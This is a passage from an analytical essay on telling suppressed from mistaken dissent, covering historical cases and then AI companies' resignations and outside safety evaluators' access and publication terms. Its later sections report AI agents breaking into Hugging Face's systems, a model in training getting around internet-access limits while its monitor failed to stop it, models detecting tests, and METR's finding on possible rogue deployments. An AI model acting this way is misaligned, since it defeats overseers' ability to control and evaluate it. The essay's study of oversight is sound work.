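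| Case | What competent people knew | Who held the credentials | Why others didn't know | What an outsider could have noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | Lysenko's theory was wrong and his methods failed | Geneticists, then Lysenko's supporters | Arrests, dismissals and a ban on teaching | Poor harvests, and geneticists abroad | Stalin's death, pressure from other scientists, Khrushchev's fall |
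| RBMK reactor | Shutdown rods could briefly increase power | The designers and their scientific institute | Neglect before the accident, omission after it | Figures and repairs that didn't fit the official story | Foreign analysis and a new Soviet commission |
| Tobacco | Smoking causes cancer | Scientists on both sides | The industry funded doubt and hid what it knew | Who paid the doubters | Whistleblowers and lawsuits |
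| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots might not recover from an MCAS failure | Boeing engineers, some acting for the FAA | Delegated staff stayed silent, and the manual omitted MCAS | Boeing staff were certifying Boeing aircraft | Two crashes |
| Canadian science | Not known | Government scientists | Officials controlled interviews | Delays, refusals and media officers at interviews | A change of government, but only in part |

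Checking credentials would have helped only in the Soviet case, where the state replaced scientists with Lysenko's supporters. Even there, a foreigner who looked only at job titles would have trusted the wrong people. In the other cases, the people who stayed silent or were silenced were usually well qualified.

The institutions seldom corrected themselves without outside pressure. Change followed a death, a disaster, a court case or an election. These cases are a poor guide to how long suppression usually lasts, because institutions that quickly and quietly correct themselves don't become famous cases.

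### Signs that recur

These cases are known because someone eventually exposed them, so they cannot show how often suppression happens. They may not be typical of suppression, since the most successful attempts would have left nothing to study. A sign of suppression is useful only if it is more common in institutions that suppress knowledge than in those that don't, and the five cases include no institutions of the second kind for comparison.

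With those limits, five signs are worth looking for.

| Sign | Soviet genetics | RBMK | Tobacco | 737 MAX | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics are punished, or expect to be | Yes | Not the main method | Not the main method | Expected | Expected |
| Important data stay closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Open disagreement suddenly stops | Yes | No | No, it lasted too long | No | No |
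| Experts abroad disagree | Yes | Only later | No clear split | After the second crash | Not known |
| Those in charge blame someone else | Saboteurs | Operators | No | Pilots | No |

Closed data is the most common sign of suppression and probably the least informative. Honest institutions also keep data closed to protect patients, trade or national security. If every institution that suppressed knowledge kept its data closed, but so did 80% of honest ones, the sign would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. It may be even weaker in AI evaluation, where developers routinely keep test data private. A change in access is more informative. If an evaluator loses access just after reporting something bad, ordinary confidentiality is a less likely explanation.

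Punishment of critics is stronger evidence, but healthy institutions also dismiss people and withdraw licences. In October 2019 the FAA revoked the certificate of the Florida repair firm that had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Indonesian aircraft, because the firm had not kept proper records. A firm in that position could say that the regulator was scapegoating it. It helps to check whether the institution gave a reason that others can verify and whether anyone answered the critic's argument. Lysenko's supporters called geneticists "fly breeders" and enemies of the people, which did not address their arguments. A complaint of persecution doesn't prove suppression either. *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, by a researcher in the long dispute over passive smoking, likened the critics' conduct to Lysenko's.

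Fear of reprisal is hard to interpret because it seems to be common even where official policy protects dissent. In Canada, 73% of the scientists surveyed in 2017 expected censure or retaliation, long after the government had told them to speak freely. The 29% of Boeing representatives who worried about what would happen if they reported pressure may therefore not be unusual for a large organisation. A change over time, or a difference between similar organisations whose staff answered the same question, would be more informative than a single figure.

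Sudden agreement among experts is rare in these cases but striking, and it can also be healthy. The large 1989 trial of heart-rhythm drugs gave cardiologists who had argued for a decade a good reason to change their minds quickly. Readers can check whether anyone can name the evidence that changed the experts' minds. When Soviet biologists suddenly agreed with Lysenko in the first week of August 1948, there were no new findings about heredity, and the only new information was that the Central Committee had approved his report.

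Open disagreement can also be a warning sign. Public disagreement about smoking persisted long after the evidence of harm had become strong, because the tobacco industry was paying to maintain it. A reader who took that disagreement as proof of a healthy field would have been wrongly reassured.

Foreign experts are most useful when they have their own data and answer to a different government. Geneticists in Stockholm could breed their own flies and wheat, so their disagreement with Moscow was strong evidence. The experts who met in Vienna in 1986 had to rely on Soviet figures, so their initial agreement added little. Regulators in different countries may also disagree without any suppression, since one may act sooner simply because it is more cautious. When several foreign authorities grounded the 737 MAX, their decisions were stronger evidence because they were responding to two similar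 crashes that anyone could verify.

Blaming an operator or pilot proves little by itself, because they do make mistakes. But outsiders can compare the explanation with the repairs. After Chernobyl, engineers replaced the shutdown rods in every other reactor of the same type, which they wouldn't have needed to do if the staff had been the whole problem. Similarly, if an AI developer blames an incident on one careless user and then makes major changes to the model's safeguards, readers have reason to ask whether the developer found other causes.

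## How to tell suppressed dissent from mistaken dissent

Soviet geneticists were right and still lost their posts, but many people who claim that an institution has silenced them are wrong. Journals and agencies reject bad arguments every day, and the people who made those arguments often feel persecuted. Both cases look much the same to an outsider, who sees a qualified critic and an institution that won't accept the criticism. Peter Duesberg and David Graham both had strong credentials and accused medical authorities of ignoring evidence, but Duesberg was wrong about AIDS, while Graham was right about the painkiller Vioxx.

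### Peter Duesberg and HIV

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had done important work on cancer-causing viruses and belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1987 he began to argue that HIV did not cause AIDS. He later blamed recreational drugs and AZT, the first drug doctors used against the virus. He lost his main federal research grant, and his supporters saw this as punishment for dissent.

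Other scientists did answer him. Duesberg attributed AIDS in people with haemophilia to the clotting products they took. Researchers could test this in British patients, because those with severe haemophilia generally used these products but only some had caught HIV from them. Sarah Darby and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 1995 that the yearly death rate among uninfected patients had stayed at about 8 per 1,000, while among infected patients it had reached 81 per 1,000 by 1991–92.

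South Africa's government adopted the dissenters' view anyway. President Thabo Mbeki said in 1999 that AZT was toxic and that the state would not provide it, then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. In 2000 he put Duesberg on an advisory panel. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug that reduces HIV transmission from mother to baby, although the country could have had it free for five years. It also obstructed a $72 million grant to KwaZulu-Natal province.

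*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) estimated the harm these decisions caused. For each year, it multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the difference between the share of patients who could feasibly have had antiretroviral drugs and the share who did.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Patients treated | Feasible share | Lives lost |
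|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300 lives, or about 2.2 million years of life if treatment adds an average of 6.7 years. A similar calculation for babies gives about 35,500 avoidable infections. It multiplies 60,000 infections a year by the gap in nevirapine coverage and by 47%, the amount by which the drug reduced transmission in a trial.

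The feasible share is the most debatable input. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that South Africa could have reached 50% by 2005, when Botswana reached 85% and Namibia 71%. If South Africa could have reached only 40%, the toll falls to 226,800, and if it could have matched Namibia, the toll rises to 503,300. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* summarises a different comparison by the economist Nicoli Nattrass. The Western Cape, a South African province, had defied national policy and provided the drugs. Nattrass estimated that the country could have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 if all of it had done the same. The two totals cover different periods, so it is partly luck that they are so close, but both methods put the loss in the hundreds of thousands.

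These figures measure the effect of the government's decisions. Nobody can say how many of the deaths Duesberg caused, since Mbeki might have found other advisers who told him the same thing.

### David Graham and Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published the next year, 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Merck was right.

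Graham was associate director for science in the drug safety office of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He and his co-authors used the records of 1.4 million members of a California health plan to compare Vioxx with Celebrex, a similar drug. Heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were about one and a half times as likely on the standard dose of Vioxx, and more than three times as likely on a high dose. In August 2004 Graham prepared to tell a conference in France that doctors should not prescribe the high dose.

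In November Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that his superiors had pressed him to change his conclusions and threatened to stop him from presenting them. One senior official had suggested changing the conclusions because the agency was not contemplating a warning about high doses. The FDA replied that his supervisors had offered scientific criticism and that he had revised his conclusions voluntarily. Criticism from a superior can be reasonable and still feel like an order, so both accounts may be partly true. But the agency's plans for a warning had no bearing on what the health records showed, which makes Graham's account more credible.

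Merck had withdrawn Vioxx by the time Graham testified. In a new trial, with about 1,300 patients in each group, 46 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on a placebo. Naproxen couldn't explain that difference, because the comparison group took a placebo. *The Lancet* published Graham's study in early 2005, with an estimate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That estimate is less certain than the comparison with Celebrex, because it applies risks from trials to prescriptions across the country.

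Experts still disagreed about what to do. In February 2005 an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market, though Merck never brought it back. The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 advisers had ties to companies that made such drugs, and that nine of those ten had voted for Vioxx. Without those ten advisers, the vote would have been 14 to 8 against its return.

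Graham was right about Vioxx, but that did not guarantee that his other warnings were right. He had also named five other drugs whose safety he thought needed urgent attention. The makers of Bextra and Meridia later withdrew them over safety concerns, while Crestor and Serevent stayed on sale.

### Rules for recognising harmful dissent

Philosophers of science usually welcome dissent because critics expose mistakes. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that some dissent damages knowledge itself. Their main example was climate science, where researchers had to spend time answering poor objections and personal attacks, and where some might avoid certain topics or understate their findings. They proposed four conditions that are jointly enough to make dissent harmful:

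- Wrongly rejecting the established view would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research breaks the field's accepted standards.
- The research accepts more risk to the public in order to spare producers the risk of needless regulation.
- The public and the producers are largely different people.

The tobacco industry's campaign meets all four conditions. Duesberg's dissent fits them badly, because drug companies stood to lose sales if people believed him. Biddle and Leuschner never said that their conditions covered every case, so they could still call his dissent harmful on other grounds, but their rule misses one of the deadliest examples. The rule is also lopsided when applied to AI. It could apply to someone who wrongly insists that a dangerous model is safe, but hardly ever to someone who exaggerates the danger, because a false alarm mostly hurts the producer.

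In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that nobody can apply such criteria reliably, because competent scientists disagree about which methods are acceptable and how much evidence is enough to act on. Graham's managers, for instance, could have said that his study broke accepted standards. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also warn that efforts to exclude bad dissent can deter useful critics and make the public more distrustful. In 2009, after complaints from AIDS researchers, a publisher withdrew a paper in which Duesberg and others disputed the South African death toll. Whatever the paper's faults, its withdrawal gave his supporters a new example to cite as censorship.

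This is a good argument against letting institutions use the criteria to exclude people. It is weaker against a reader who is only deciding how much to believe, because a reader who wrongly discounts a critic doesn't stop the critic from speaking.

### Five tests and how they fail

Such a reader can do without a definition of harmful dissent and ask five questions about the particular dissenter.

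| Test | Duesberg | Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Did he make specific claims that others could check? | Yes, and the evidence went against them | Yes, and a placebo trial supported the main one |
| Did he have access to the data? | Mostly what others had published | Health records of 1.4 million people |
| Did dissent cost him anything? | A major grant | Conflict with his superiors, though he kept his job |
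| Did peers outside the institution's reach support him? | A few, including a Nobel laureate | Co-authors at the health plan, and cardiologists elsewhere |
| Did the institution answer his argument? | Yes, with data | Only in part |

Specific claims are useful because other people can test them. Duesberg's claims were specific enough to test, and they failed. Vagueness is a bad sign, but an honest insider may have to be vague because of a confidentiality agreement.

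Dissenters with access to data are more likely to be right, but they can still be wrong. In 2001 a group of American cardiologists used published trials and other public data to raise concerns about Vioxx. Insiders may see only their own part of an organisation, as Ed Pierson did at Boeing.

Personal sacrifice is the test that people most often overrate. Someone who gives up money or a career is probably sincere, but Duesberg also made sacrifices, and he was wrong to deny that HIV causes AIDS. Where the law protects dissenters, an honest critic may not have had to sacrifice anything.

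Support from peers is weak evidence that a dissenter is right if the peers haven't looked at the evidence or already share the dissenter's outlook. The chemist Kary Mullis doubted that HIV caused AIDS, but he had won his Nobel Prize for a method of copying DNA and had not researched the disease, so his support added little to the case for that view.

An institution's answer can also mislead. Merck answered its critics directly with a plausible claim about naproxen, but the claim was wrong. Scientists may also ignore an objection because they have already refuted it many times, so a reader should look for earlier answers before treating silence as evasion.

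### Warnings from people who left AI companies

So many people left AI companies with public warnings in 2026 that one of them, David Robinson, called his own resignation "something of a cliché". Some of their claims are much easier to check than others. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned in February that the world was in peril but, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, did not specify why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI that month over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported that she feared the company would abandon its promise to keep ads from influencing answers. Outsiders could investigate whether ads do so by comparing answers.

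Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a contract with the Pentagon. According to Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Turner said the contract had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A lawyer with a copy of the contract could determine whether that is true.

The two resignations that attracted most attention, Robinson's and Jacob Coxon's, mixed observations with predictions.

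| | What he could observe | What he fears |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | How fast new models improved, how they behaved in tests, what colleagues said privately | AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 |
| David Robinson | How OpenAI prepared its launches, and the backgrounds of the colleagues he met | Attacks on power and water systems and, later, an AI that people can't shut down |

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts accusing both companies of irresponsibility reached more than 100 million people overnight.

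Many of those people may have assumed that he had witnessed misconduct. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he told an interviewer that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. He did describe models that now recognise when they are being tested and take this into account, a behaviour other evaluators can look for. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere. He objected that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

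Coxon's resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic hid something, and better evidence of what people who build these models expect. His work helped him judge how quickly the models were improving, but it was less help in judging whether humans would lose control of them. He said only that this could happen by the end of 2027, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't.

Senior colleagues backed Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, while also publishing a plan to keep building. Anthropic risks little by agreeing in general terms that AI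 is dangerous, because it has long presented itself as the careful developer. Fortune mentioned sceptics who see such warnings as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan is stronger evidence, since it is hard to see how it helps the company.

Someone outside these companies may disagree entirely. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford, calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that owes its prominence to science fiction, and compares it to an alien landing. His low estimate doesn't depend on the companies' shared outlook, but it is no easier to check than Coxon's high one.

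Robinson's criticism is easier to assess. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, oversaw them for 12 major launches, and led the drafting of the company's current rules for judging a model's risks. In an essay for The Atlantic, which thezvi quotes at length, he wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could refute this by naming a few such people. Its statement, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quoted, said that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, which doesn't address whom it hires. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, did address the point and called the core of the critique correct, even though saying so went against his employer's interest.

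Robinson also cited incidents that Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* describes. After OpenAI's AI agents got loose in the summer, the company improved its security. A model in training later got around the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. OpenAI had disclosed these incidents itself, so readers don't have to take Robinson's word that they happened, but they still have to decide whether he is right to blame a culture of releasing systems and fixing problems afterwards.

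There is evidence on the other side. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" argued that gradual release was how the company had learned about the dangers. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that OpenAI had also cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor test results, days before the essay appeared, so bad results can evidently stop a launch there. This is compatible with Robinson's complaint, which was mainly about missing backup safeguards. His complaint gives a reader little reason to think that the figures in OpenAI's safety reports were false.

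David Robinson's predictions deserve less weight than his account of OpenAI. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that loss of control worried him most but was probably still some way off. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as a fairly reliable narrator because he joined OpenAI sceptical of both enthusiasts and doomsayers. It also notes that he was not a programmer and might have absorbed some of the company's assumptions in his three years there.

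### Who speaks and what they stand to gain

Employees who leave a company alarmed are more likely to write essays about it than those who leave content, so a large company will produce some public warnings however careful it is. Suppose a developer has 3,000 technical staff, and each year one in 300 would resign with a warning if the developer were careful, and one in 100 if it were reckless. A careful developer would average 10 such resignations a year and a reckless one 30, so the public can learn almost nothing from a single resignation. If people decide independently, a year with 20 resignations is about seven times as likely at a reckless developer as at a careful one, while a year with 15 is more than thirty times as likely at a careful one. Nobody knows the real rates, so the number of AI resignations is hard to interpret.

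The decisions are not independent either. The newsletter thezvi credits Coxon with setting off a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they had kept to themselves once others do so. If that is right, later resignations partly reflect his, and a reader shouldn't count each as a separate warning. But the later resignations may also show that concern was already widespread and that employees had been afraid to voice it.

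The views of staff who stay are harder to learn. Some may be satisfied, while others may hope to change the company from inside or fear for their jobs, especially at OpenAI, which had just dismissed three safety researchers. Some do speak publicly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Signing the request did not require them to call their own employers reckless. Some who leave stay quiet for financial reasons. A company may let departing staff keep shares they have already earned only if they promise not to disparage it, according to 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司*.

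Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning. Money therefore seems a poor explanation for the warning, although he gained a worldwide audience. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his alone. OpenAI has a spokesman too, and neither side's publicity has much bearing on whether the company employs enough safety engineers. Both developers were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, so employees who stayed and offered reassurance also had money at stake.

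## How AI developers can influence the people who evaluate them

A developer controls an outside evaluator's access to unreleased models and staff, and often the evaluator's right to publish. It can use any of these to soften a verdict without asking anyone to lie. Money or a shared outlook can also soften a verdict, even if the developer does nothing. Much of the public evidence concerns METR, which has worked with most of the leading developers and publishes details of the terms it accepted.

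### Access to models and records

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access, information and time can make outside evaluations less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

A few extra days of access can make a large difference to an evaluation. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, examine its internal records. According to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out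 gaps in the data.

The researchers couldn't read everything themselves, even in six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. One researcher later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. If they had left after two days, they would have written their report from less complete transcripts.

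The fullest account of what an evaluator gives up in return for access is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, in which METR assessed whether AI agents at work inside the companies could slip out of human control. It had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI.
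2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. They could comment on it but not block it.

METR considered the lack of a veto a meaningful improvement, because under some earlier arrangements it had to submit reports for approval. But a company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of information at step 3, which came after METR had written its private report on that company.

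This silent exit does less damage to the published findings than one might expect. Suppose METR's private reports are right 90% of the time, and half the companies that get a bad one leave. A safe company is still nine times as likely as a dangerous one to get a good report and stay, because only companies with bad reports leave. But the option to leave silently makes absences hard to interpret, since a developer missing from the public report might have left after a bad result, refused to join, or never been invited.

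A company that can withdraw from an evaluation also has leverage to ask for gentler treatment, and an evaluator that has spent weeks on the work has a reason to agree. Favorable reports would then be weaker evidence too.

METR acknowledged that it had felt this kind of pressure. It wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions (material removed from a report at a company's request). It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It told readers about redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some details that supported its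 main claims were removed without a note.

Evaluators are right to leave out claims they can't defend, but they would bias the report if they held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones.

METR said it stood by its claims and conclusions, but this is weak evidence of honesty because a captured evaluator would say the same. METR's admissions are stronger evidence, because it could have left them out and critics were bound to quote them. They make it less likely that METR was hiding a larger concession, but readers still can't tell how much the concessions it described changed the report.

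It helps more to look at whether the findings favor the companies. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents couldn't have made these deployments highly robust. The first conclusion goes against METR's interest in staying on good terms with the companies. That interest could help explain the second, which the companies would have preferred to hear.

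### The right to publish

A publication right is a contract term that lets an evaluator publish findings without the developer's approval. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators. By 8 October, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

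Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

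The Reuters account of the talks relies on unnamed sources who may have had a stake in the outcome. But Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, and Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators.

On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which CNA and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier, and METR is in the third. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the terms at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises them. In the table, OpenAI's redaction terms for METR, Transluce and Goodfire are the standard practice it described to Reuters. A dash marks a point that CNA's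 account of Anthropic's tiers doesn't cover.

| Agreement | Access | Developer's veto | Redaction | Right to protest a redaction | Use of staff interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Narrow investigations | Yes | Anthropic must approve the report | — | — |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No | Allowed | Yes, in public | — |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Yes, without revealing what Anthropic removed | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague |
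| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | OpenAI says it doesn't seek one | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI selects the staff, and must attest to what they say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI and METR | Records and models from one large training run | OpenAI says it doesn't seek one | Confidential information | Can disclose major redactions | Discussions with the staff responsible, as needed |
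| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, tests and safety documents, for six weeks | No publication of results about internal-only models | Confidential information | Can disclose major redactions | Only researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI says it doesn't seek one | Confidential information | Can disclose major redactions | Discussions with the staff responsible, as needed |

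METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest in the table. Six METR employees have office space and company hardware there. If Anthropic removed a crucial passage, METR could say publicly that it disagreed. Readers would then know that something was wrong, but not what it was.

Anthropic's first tier is effectively a probation period. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. A company can reasonably test a new partner before giving it sensitive information, but this arrangement also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic while Anthropic can still block its report. A reassuring review on these terms is weaker evidence than the same review from an evaluator that already had full rights.

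The veto would matter less if everyone knew when to expect SecureBio's review, because a missing review would then look suspicious, for the reasons Milgrom gave. Without a promised date, readers can't tell a suppressed review from a late one.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence on which the finding depends. Readers would then see the finding without some of the evidence for it, and would have to rely more on Apollo's competence and independence.

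The terms for staff interviews are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule is defensible, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. But it relies on OpenAI to confirm evidence against itself, from employees OpenAI selected. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers could then treat repeated refusals as a warning.

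Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public can't test those models, so it has no other way of learning what Transluce found. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi observed that this looks a lot like contract work. Both engagements may make OpenAI's models safer while telling the public little.

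On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Mother Jones and thezvi concluded that the November agreements fall short of that promise. The assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Thezvi still welcomed the agreements as a voluntary first step with credible partners.

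OpenAI plans further assessments, including one by Transluce in early 2027 that would last about eight weeks and have broader access. If later agreements repeat the November limits instead of expanding access, it will be harder to believe that the company intended those limits only for a cautious pilot.

### Editing without removing facts

A developer can also affect a report by commenting on a draft. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the two groups said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

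A company's feedback often improves a draft report, since the company may know that a sentence is wrong. But feedback can also change the report's emphasis and tone, which matter a great deal to non-experts, who may remember only the general impression. Two reports could contain the same facts and leave readers with very different ideas of how badly the company had behaved.

The researchers also said they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They may have been right, because the public would learn less overall if a harsh report led every developer to refuse the next investigation. But a reader deciding how bad this incident was has to allow for the possibility that the researchers might have softened their language.

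An accurate statement that a developer redacted nothing from a review can also leave readers with much less evidence than the evaluator had. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were not dangerously speeding up research. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but Anthropic's own report relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its work. METR saw some of this material but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

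### Employees who talk to evaluators

An evaluator with full access to a company's files still needs its staff to explain them, because staff know which test went badly and which document to ask for. At Boeing, several employees knew of worrying results that never reached the regulator.

Between Altman's promise in September and the agreements in November, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, sets out what they wrote on X:

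- Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation. Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason for the dismissal only verbally, as the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and provided no details.
- Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual".
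- Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work, she said, and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said all three dismissed employees had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, who had urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, and none of the three responded to NPR's interview requests.

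Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the employees handled, what the policies allowed and how OpenAI treated other people who broke them. Both accounts may also be partly right. Korbak could have broken a rule while trying to give METR a fuller picture, and OpenAI could have enforced that rule more strictly because the information went to an evaluator. Wang said her case concerned an email account, not a conversation with evaluators, so finding that OpenAI treated one of the three unfairly wouldn't settle the other two cases.

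Documents could settle some of these points. If OpenAI gave Korbak written reasons at the time, it could show them to an independent reviewer. But an employer may have good legal reasons not to publish personnel records, so its silence about the details isn't strong evidence that it has none.

The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because staff don't know the details either. Wang thought the message to her former colleagues was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. If they believe this, they may answer an evaluator's questions accurately but volunteer nothing. The evaluator would learn less and might not notice.

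Later events give each side some support. Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. According to METR's *Updates*, METR had also published the results of a three-week exercise in October, in which one of its employees and a Redwood employee looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. But Balesni wrote on X that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, which Altman had already promised in full. All three former employees regarded the November agreements as a retreat from that promise.

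### Who pays METR

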